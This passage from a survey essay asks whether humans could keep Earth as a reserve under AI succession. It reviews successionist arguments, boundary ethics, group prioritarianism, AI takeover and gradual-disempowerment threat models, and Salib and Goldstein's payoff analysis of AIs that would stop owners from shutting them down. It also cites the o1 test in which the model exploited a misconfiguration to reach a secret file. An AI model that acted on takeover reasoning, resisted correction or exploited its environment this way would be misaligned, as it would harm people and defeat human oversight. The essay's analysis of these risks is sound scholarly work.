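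He therefore weighs extinction against other deaths, giving no special weight to future humans. He would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, preventing 800 million expected deaths. He would reject a decade's delay that cut the risk by one point, preventing 80 million, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die of disease and old age in the meantime.

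A critic in the comments under *A reflection on the posts I have written* thinks one strand of this reasoning comes close to a Nazi-style view, on which genocide is fine if the replacements produce more utility. Barnett replies that extinction would be a devastating tragedy and that he doesn't want anyone "forcibly replaced". He does accept peaceful disempowerment, which he describes in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. Humans would lose most of their relative wealth, prestige and political power but keep their lives and a good standard of living, as many landed aristocrats did during the Industrial Revolution. It wouldn't count as peaceful if AIs stole humanity's wealth or made the planet too hot to live on.

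A commenter doubts the comparison between humans and aristocrats. Aristocrats lost their position because other people earned wages, the commenter argues, whereas AIs would probably earn no more than it costs to run them, and humans start out owning everything. Humans could therefore keep their position for much longer than Barnett suggests. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) count on investment income to support people once automation has pushed wages down. Humans would then depend on their property, like Hanson's retirees.

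Barnett could presumably accept a reserve that its residents own like any other land, but hardly one that excludes AIs for being AIs. His view also doesn't entitle later generations of humans to a place if today's owners sell their land or have no children.

JKM (2026) shares his suspicion of human privilege, and in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias* accuses effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, of quietly giving humans a special status despite professing impartiality. According to survey figures that a commenter posted under *A reflection on the posts I have written*, 47% of respondents from the movement disagreed that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological entities, and 22% agreed. Among those who considered AI risk a top priority, slightly more agreed than disagreed.

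Barnett's position is mild compared with some forms of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. The philosopher Derek Shiller defended one of the most radical forms in 2017, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He argued that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice. He concluded that if artificial creatures could have better lives than humans, humans should engineer their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. Nobody now alive would have to die early, since the species would end if people stopped having children. But a reserve for humans on Earth would withhold some of those resources. If someone proposed giving the artificial creatures the rest of the universe instead, Shiller could reply, as Haggstrom did to Bostrom, that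 better lives elsewhere don't make up for the ones a reserve prevents here.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that people should prepare for succession by AI rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect it: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. These are reasons to expect succession, but thinking it good also requires sharing his view of AIs as offspring to be proud of. Sutton accepts that AIs may displace humans altogether. He wants people to pursue local goals instead of dictating the universe's future, and a reserve for humans might count as a local goal, but he doesn't guarantee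 that humans would have one.

Daniel Faggella, the founder of the research firm Emerj, wants humanity to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* brought the idea to a business audience. In an interview for NonZero Newsletter (2026), he discussed successions to avoid and two traits of a worthy successor, which he identifies in his writings as consciousness and the ability to keep developing new powers. Under his definition, humans would lose control, but no one would have to die. A reserve for humans could exist, but only as long as the successor wanted one.

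Faggella also hosts an interview series, The Trajectory. Its episode *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* explores the astronomer Martin Rees's belief that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design. Under the title's condition, humans would keep their claim against machines that aren't conscious, however capable.

### What boundaries protect

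Successionists and many of their opponents argue about whose preferred use of matter should prevail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this leaves out much of ordinary morality. The title of his essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) refers to an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would take people apart for their atoms. A powerful enough utilitarian would, in theory, do the same to make hedonium. Carlsmith thinks decent people, unlike either, give some weight to what others want, even others with strange values, and so respect boundaries. A boundary is a line around a person's body, property or territory that others shouldn't cross, even to make better use of what is inside.

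People often confuse the fear that AIs might kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments with the fear that AIs might end up with most of the power and spend the future's resources on something worthless. To separate the two, Carlsmith imagines a sect that appeared in the 1960s, the humans who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they use their own money to fill their backyards, garages and warehouses with paperclips. A liberal society has no grounds to object, because what they do with their property is their own business, like a neighbour's stamp collection.

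The sect then prospers, because its members are cleverer, more productive and better organized than other people, who grow richer by trading with them. They become more powerful than all other groups combined without breaking a law or deceiving anyone. Carlsmith stipulates that they will keep respecting everyone's basic rights. Other people keep secure backyards, very large by today's standards, but the sect turns most of the roughly twenty billion reachable galaxies into paperclips.

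Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from murder and theft. Nobody has taken the distant galaxies from the other humans, who never owned them. The other humans have lost a race to settle empty land. People may compete in such a race, but they can't claim self-defence, and if they attack the sect to win it, they become the aggressors.

This gives humans a strong claim to Earth, where they already live and own things, even if an AI could make better use of the planet. It gives much less support to Bostrom's Milky Way reserve or to permanent human control of a tenth of all resources. It also protects landowners only against people who would take their land, because selling it crosses no boundary. Carlsmith acknowledges that a world could respect property and law while every sentient being was gradually outcompeted.

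The argument also applies to AIs. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would include all of humanity, not only the programmers, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith asks why this should stop at humans if the world already contains AIs whose interests matter. Excluding them for not being human is speciesism. Excluding them because their values differ would also exclude many humans, and programmers who fully applied that reasoning would include only themselves. Peaceful AIs should therefore have some influence over the society they share with humans, and private space to pursue their own goals, such as making paperclips.

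Carlsmith doesn't claim a settled theory of boundaries, and several of the gaps matter for a human reserve. Respecting boundaries doesn't mean letting parents torture a child at home, and it wouldn't mean letting anyone torture digital minds on a home computer. A human reserve, like a human share, would therefore need policing. Carlsmith also leaves open whether society may tax rich paperclip-makers to help the poor, and poor digital minds might demand a similar tax on humans who hold a whole planet.

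He has no account of how things first come to be owned, and wonders whether wild animals have rights to their territory. Humans would own all the land when the first AIs arrived, largely because humans were there first, and a newcomer could reasonably ask why that should settle ownership permanently. Finally, many people who believe in rights think that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake, and the well-being that digital minds could get from a planet might be enough.

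### Counting humans as a group

None of this will persuade someone who thinks that only well-being matters. In 2024, the philosopher Frank Hong tried to show that even such a person can oppose replacing humanity. The usual theories of well-being support replacement. If ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times a happy human's well-being, replace that human, total and average well-being both rise. The result is also better under prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. For example, if it counts the square root of each individual's well-being, the human contributes 1 and the newcomers contribute 10 each, or 100 in all. The same reasoning supports repeating the replacement until no humans remain.

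Hong's group prioritarianism gives the extra weight to groups. Let *x*ₕ and *x*ₛ be the percentages of all resources that go to humans and to super-beneficiaries, and let *w*ₕ and *w*ₛ be functions that give the well-being each group gets from its part. The goodness of the outcome is

*O* = *g*(*w*ₕ(*x*ₕ)) + *g*(*w*ₛ(*x*ₛ)),

where *g* is an increasing concave function, so each extra unit of a group's well-being adds less than the one before. In Hong's example, super-beneficiaries get a thousand times as much well-being from the same resources, and *g* is the square root. If humans get one unit of well-being from each percent of resources, the results are:

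| Humans get | Super-beneficiaries get | Goodness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 230.7 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 316.4 |
| 0% | 100% | 316.2 |

The best division gives humans about 0.1%. Leaving them with nothing lowers the total by only a twentieth of one percent, so the theory ranks extinction as only slightly worse. If maintaining the human share lowered the total by more than that, the theory would favor extinction. If super-beneficiaries were ten thousand times as efficient, the best division would give humans 0.01%, which matches Shulman and Bostrom's policy C. If *g* is a logarithm instead, the best division is half each, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are, and leaving humans with nothing is infinitely bad. Hong doesn't say which function is right.

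The result also depends on how minds are grouped. The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each mind is its own group, and total utilitarianism if all minds form one group. Hong suggests drawing group boundaries where membership explains large differences in well-being, as it would between humans and super-beneficiaries. But AIs may differ as much among themselves. If they formed nine equally efficient groups, the human share under the logarithmic version would fall from a half to a tenth.

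Hong avoids a duty to create new groups by holding that populations containing different groups can't be ranked against each other. He accepts the ugly consequence that splitting a population in two by oppressing some of its members doesn't make the world worse. He also assumes that sacrificing humanity would be wrong and looks for a theory that fits. This helps people who already agree with him stay consistent, but it gives convinced successionists little reason to change their minds.

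### Taking humanity's side

*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of three books, argues that certain ethical principles may require a "radical deprioritization" of humanity. Readers can accept that result or reject the principles because they find it absurd. People who reject the principles often say that humans are entitled to favour humans.

*Should the Future Be Human?* (2024), by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a quarrel in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of speciesism. Alexander would be happier about successors that were conscious, existed as individuals and cared about things like art and philosophy, but even then he feels some resistance. He compares the situation to an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and settle Earth, which he says humans would want to fight even if the aliens had a perfectly good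 civilization of their own.

The example is weaker than it looks because the aliens are invaders, and respect for boundaries justifies fighting them without any partiality towards humans. A better test would be aliens who harm nobody and offer a fair price for the planet. Many people would still want to refuse the offer, but few would think they had a right to attack the aliens.

Commenters under *The standard case for delaying AI* more openly favor humans. One is happy to "bite the bullet" and value the continuation of human civilization over an AI civilization that killed everyone. Another says AIs probably won't care about the same things as humans, so a universe under their control would be worse "by our lights". Barnett asks whose values "our" refers to, since humans disagree so much. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see whether they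 still sound fair.

Barnett's substitution works well against anyone who would deny AIs all rights because they aren't human. People who denied rights to other races also said they were looking after their own. But favouring one's own isn't always bigotry. Parents may spend their money on their own children, though they may not take food from someone else's. Such partiality would permit humans to keep Earth for their descendants, if Earth is rightfully theirs, but not to enslave conscious AIs or claim every galaxy. It also gives humans a reason to turn down a good offer for the land, which boundaries do not.

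A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* sees a dilemma for anyone who rules out successionism altogether. If humans come first because they have the power, a stronger AI could claim priority for the same reason. If something else determines value, replacing humans might turn out to be best. Defenders of partiality can reply that they favour humans as parents favour their own children, for reasons that depend on neither power nor an impartial standard. But AIs could favour other AIs for the same kind of reason, so partiality alone can't settle who should have Earth if both humans and AIs want it.

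## Whether a reserve would be granted and would last, 2023 to 2026

A good claim to Earth protects humans only if those who could take the planet leave it alone. AIs with goals of their own may one day be able to take it. Some people who want faster AI development expect these AIs not to take it, because the Solar System is so large that nobody would need Earth.

### A gap in the swarm

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answers this hope with a calculation. A superintelligence might surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of orbiting solar collectors that captures nearly all its light. The collectors would give off waste heat as infrared, which plants can't live on, so Earth would go dark unless the AI left a gap. Earth's disc has an area of π*R*², where *R* is its radius. At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, sunlight has spread over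 a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth therefore intercepts *R*²/4*d*² of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, head of the luxury group LVMH, is $77.

The billionaire Bernard Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. Similarly, an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would have slightly less energy for its other goals, and if it cared nothing for humans, it would get nothing in return.

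Humans might offer to pay for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault would enjoy it that much, he can buy one for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage doesn't protect people if a stronger party could make better use of their resources. For example, when cars arrived, many horses went to the glue factory because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

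All this assumes that at least one AI would want the whole Sun. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep training AIs that don't give up, since those solve more problems and earn more money. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program it had to break into failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfiguration and used it to start the program with a command that printed the secret file. That is good evidence of persistence within a task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy. He argues more convincingly that one such AI would be enough, and that a contented AI might build a more ambitious one to serve it.

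Yudkowsky later clarified that he was refuting only the claim that AIs would spare Earth because the Solar System is large. If an AI cared about humans, the Solar System's size would hardly matter, because eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

The sunlight figure also understates what an AI would give up by leaving Earth as a reserve, because Earth is a source of materials too. Earth's mass is about three millionths of the Sun's, a fraction some 6,600 times larger than its share of the Sun's light. Its materials are also the closest ones for an AI that starts here. The post *On Eating the Sun* points out that using up Earth would probably supply enough energy to work out how to use the Sun. An AI in a hurry might therefore want Earth most at the beginning, before it had other resources.

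### A very small amount of care

In 2023, Christiano argued that AIs might spare humans out of a very slight concern for them. He thinks humans would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker beings want, and that AIs could have a similar trace of kindness. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times what Earth receives. That share of an AI's resources would not quite cover the matter in Earth if the AI had only the Solar System, but it easily would once the AI had reached a few other stars.

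Human behaviour gives this argument mixed support. People pay for nature reserves, but they spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Slight concern may be enough to make people help when helping takes almost no sacrifice, but not when it conflicts with a stronger desire. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post, replies that farm animals suffer because people want something from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to mistreat them. The post predicts that AIs trained on human writing would care about humans about as much as humans would care about a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which they presumably wouldn't want to see die out if they could save it safely and with few resources.

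Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied to Christiano that an AI's care might not take a form humans want. For example, in the discussion under the LessWrong post, its author suggests that the way to preserve humanity with the fewest resources might be to digitize everyone at once, use Earth for industry, and upload or rebuild people later. An AI willing to spend even fewer resources could let everyone die and restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Either AI could truthfully claim to have saved humanity, but neither would have kept a place for the unenhanced humans who live on Earth now. One commenter mentions that the billionaire Jeff Bezos raised Apollo rocket engines from the sea floor and gave them to a museum. Rich people do pay for things that others value, but they choose which ones. Christiano's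 argument is therefore a plausible reason to expect that some humans would survive, but a much weaker reason to expect a reserve.

### Losing Earth without a takeover

Humans could also lose their place without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they need people to run. Voting and consumer choice matter too, but they work partly because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fight. As AIs take over people's roles, institutions lose their main reason to look after people.

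Wages make up about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money by working. If AIs do the work, most of that money stops reaching people. Kulveit and colleagues describe two stages. In relative disempowerment, humans live well on investments or state payments, like Hanson's retired humans, but direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making things that only humans need. If nobody could sell the reserve, AIs could not bid for its land. Its residents would still need medicines, spare parts and perhaps power from outside, and someone to enforce the ban on sales.

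Culture could weaken residents' will to keep the reserve. Ideas used to need human hosts, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. AIs can now produce and spread ideas themselves, which removes that limit. They can also test which messages work on people much faster than people can learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder outcome to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence on the states around them. In a worse one, residents might come to believe that keeping Earth for themselves is selfish, whether or not the arguments for that are good.

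States matter most, since they would have to defend the reserve. Governments have historically needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which helped people win schooling and political rights. A government that lives off taxes on AI profits and has automated police has much less reason to listen to its citizens. Moravec's plan for humans to tax robot companies and live on the proceeds would create such a government, so the rule that only humans may vote would have to hold without the pressures that have supported voting rights until now. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government depends somewhat less on taxpayers, but Norway still needs its people as workers and soldiers.

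These changes reinforce one another. Companies that replace workers can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the resulting laws help them replace more workers. A country that held back would fall behind those that didn't. Aligning each AI with its owner wouldn't solve the problem, because the owners would still compete.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption affects any forecast of dates, though progress has not stopped so far. An interruption would give people time to protect themselves, but the mechanism requires only that AIs eventually do most work better and more cheaply than humans.

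### What it costs to protect the weak

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, Carlsmith discussed the role of competition. He distinguished labour, the values that direct it and the things those values protect. When parents hire a security guard, for example, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. Similarly, AIs could do all the work and fight all the wars on behalf of humans who can do neither. On this view, humans can lose every job and still keep Earth, as long as powerful AIs want them to have it.

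That hope depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power, then use the power for something better. Carlsmith doubts that this always holds. Agents with good values may refuse to lie, steal or cross boundaries, in his earlier sense of the word. They may also have to protect frail biological humans, while their rivals don't. Guarding a planet of people who need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures ties up resources and gives an enemy something to threaten.

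The hardest rivals to deal with are what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. He imagines a race between galaxies in which burning up a whole galaxy makes the next trip 1% faster. An agent that wants to make paperclips would agree with the other racers to stop wasting galaxies, but a locust wouldn't, because it wants to burn them. Carlsmith notes that defenders may turn out to have the advantage in space warfare, in which case a reserve could hold out with modest forces, but nobody knows whether they will.

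The obvious remedy is to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or to stop them before they grow strong. This could require limits on reproduction, space settlement and weapons, and an authority powerful enough to enforce them everywhere. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need a lot of this control, but it frightens him because it could turn into tyranny or end growth and discovery. Residents of a reserve would also face the danger that an authority able to keep everyone else off Earth could take it for itself.

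### Making peace pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for protection that doesn't require such a guardian. They consider AIs roughly as powerful as humans, with goals that humans don't share. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. The owner has every reason to shut down or retrain an AI that pursues its own goals, and the AI has every reason to stop the owner for good. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with a table of payoffs, shown here with the humans' payoff first:

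| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AIs. This makes it a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 from peace.

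Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then offer a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court could enforce a bargain of that size, but not a promise not to attack, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. If each such trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Peace is then the better choice for each side, provided it expects the other to keep the peace. A side that expects an attack should still strike first, so Salib and Goldstein also value a law granting AIs these rights as a public signal that humans intend to trade.

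Their numbers are only illustrative and leave out impatience, which they suggest more trades would offset. That isn't always enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. An AI that discounted each successive trade by 0.1% would gain at most 3,000 from trading for ever, and would do better to attack. Larger or more frequent trades would make peace more attractive, but a short planning horizon could still make attacking the better choice.

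War destroys resources, which gives both sides another reason to keep the peace. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. If AIs had a 99% chance of winning the same war, they could expect 79.2% from it and humans 0.8%, so both sides would still prefer peace if humans kept between 0.8% and 20.8%. But if the AIs were certain to win and war would destroy only 0.001% of resources, they would concede at most 0.001%, a tenth of the 0.01% share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. An indifferent AI would therefore spare Earth if it would lose more by taking it than it would gain, which is a better reason for hope than the size of the Solar System. However, that loss would probably shrink as AIs improved.

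### When humans have nothing left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans have nothing to offer. Humans could sell land and other resources only until the AIs owned them. After that, peace would depend on the value of human labour.

They expect this value to last longer than most people think, even if AIs do everything better. They imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is short of computer chips. Any computing time it uses to steer repair robots can't be used to find primes. Humans don't need chips to live, so the AI gains by hiring them to look after its servers and paying them in something it can spare. A more intelligent AI would still gain from hiring them, and might even offer higher wages.

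The result is different if the AI is short of energy. Humans then use up what it needs, and it does best to take over the power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein reply that a more capable AI might build fusion reactors and run short of chips again. That may well happen during a transition. In the long run, however, an AI could turn matter and energy into more chips and robots, so it would be short of the same matter and energy that humans are made of and live on. An AI that wanted all the energy it could get would build a Dyson swarm, for example. Trade could therefore protect humans while AIs are strong but not overwhelming, and leave them exposed afterwards.

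Salib and Goldstein say that giving AIs rights makes no difference if an AI can defeat humans with almost no loss to itself. They would refuse AIs any right to copy or improve themselves without oversight, since either could upset the balance of power. So their scheme still needs much of the control that worries Carlsmith.

Property rights could protect people who have nothing to sell if AIs came to rely on those rights too. Guive Assadi, interviewed in episode 48 of AXRP (2026), would let AIs with lasting, consistent goals earn wages and own shares, bonds and land. Like Hanson's ems, these AIs would have a reason to oppose confiscation even from owners who are no longer useful, because a better model might make any of them useless too. This is a stronger basis for a reserve than human labour, but it fails if the AIs can agree on a rule that protects their property and not that of humans.

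### Treaties that enforce themselves

Bostrom and Shulman think ordinary political stability isn't enough. If wars, revolutions and confiscations continued at their historical rate, but in a society that ran at digital speed, no human could expect to live through them all. An upheaval that came once a century would come every five weeks in a society that ran a thousand times faster, or about 800 times in an 80-year life.

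They also doubt that present borders and property would be a stable basis for peace, because nearly all future resources lie in space. A society that could use those resources would soon far outgrow one that couldn't. It might not attack at first, but once it was strong enough, it could get its way by threats with little loss to itself. This is a problem for anyone who would give up the rest of the universe to keep Earth. A smaller reserve leaves more for other people, but it also gives its residents less to defend it with.

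One of their suggestions is a treaty bot, an AI built to enforce a particular agreement. Exact copies could enforce it wherever it applied, and copying would keep their commitment to it from drifting over the generations. Two parties who distrust each other could build the bot together in a way that lets both understand how it works, but this fails if one of them can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Alternatively, the less skilled party could build the bot and the more skilled party could inspect it, as long as the builder is skilled enough to make one that can do the job.

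Humans couldn't find the flaws a superintelligence hid, and any guard they built alone would be too weak to restrain it. A treaty bot for Earth would therefore have to be working before AIs became much more capable than the people checking them, and then keep pace with every later AI without changing its purpose. Making such protection permanent is also dangerous because the same technology could enforce tyranny, as Bostrom and Shulman point out. They want several groups in society to share control of any AI police or military force, so that nobody can use it for a coup.

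Their other suggestion, a large majority of digital minds who want the arrangement to continue, would spread the guardian's job across a population. No single flaw would end the arrangement unless the minds were all copies that shared that flaw. The majority could also settle space and grow along with everyone else, so the residents of Earth would not have to match their rivals' strength. The objection that the minds' makers engineered their consent concerns the arrangement's fairness rather than how long it would last. A small group with other aims could end the arrangement if it multiplied faster through copying and outnumbered the majority. To prevent this, the majority would have to control who may create new minds, and how many, everywhere that such a group could find energy and hardware.
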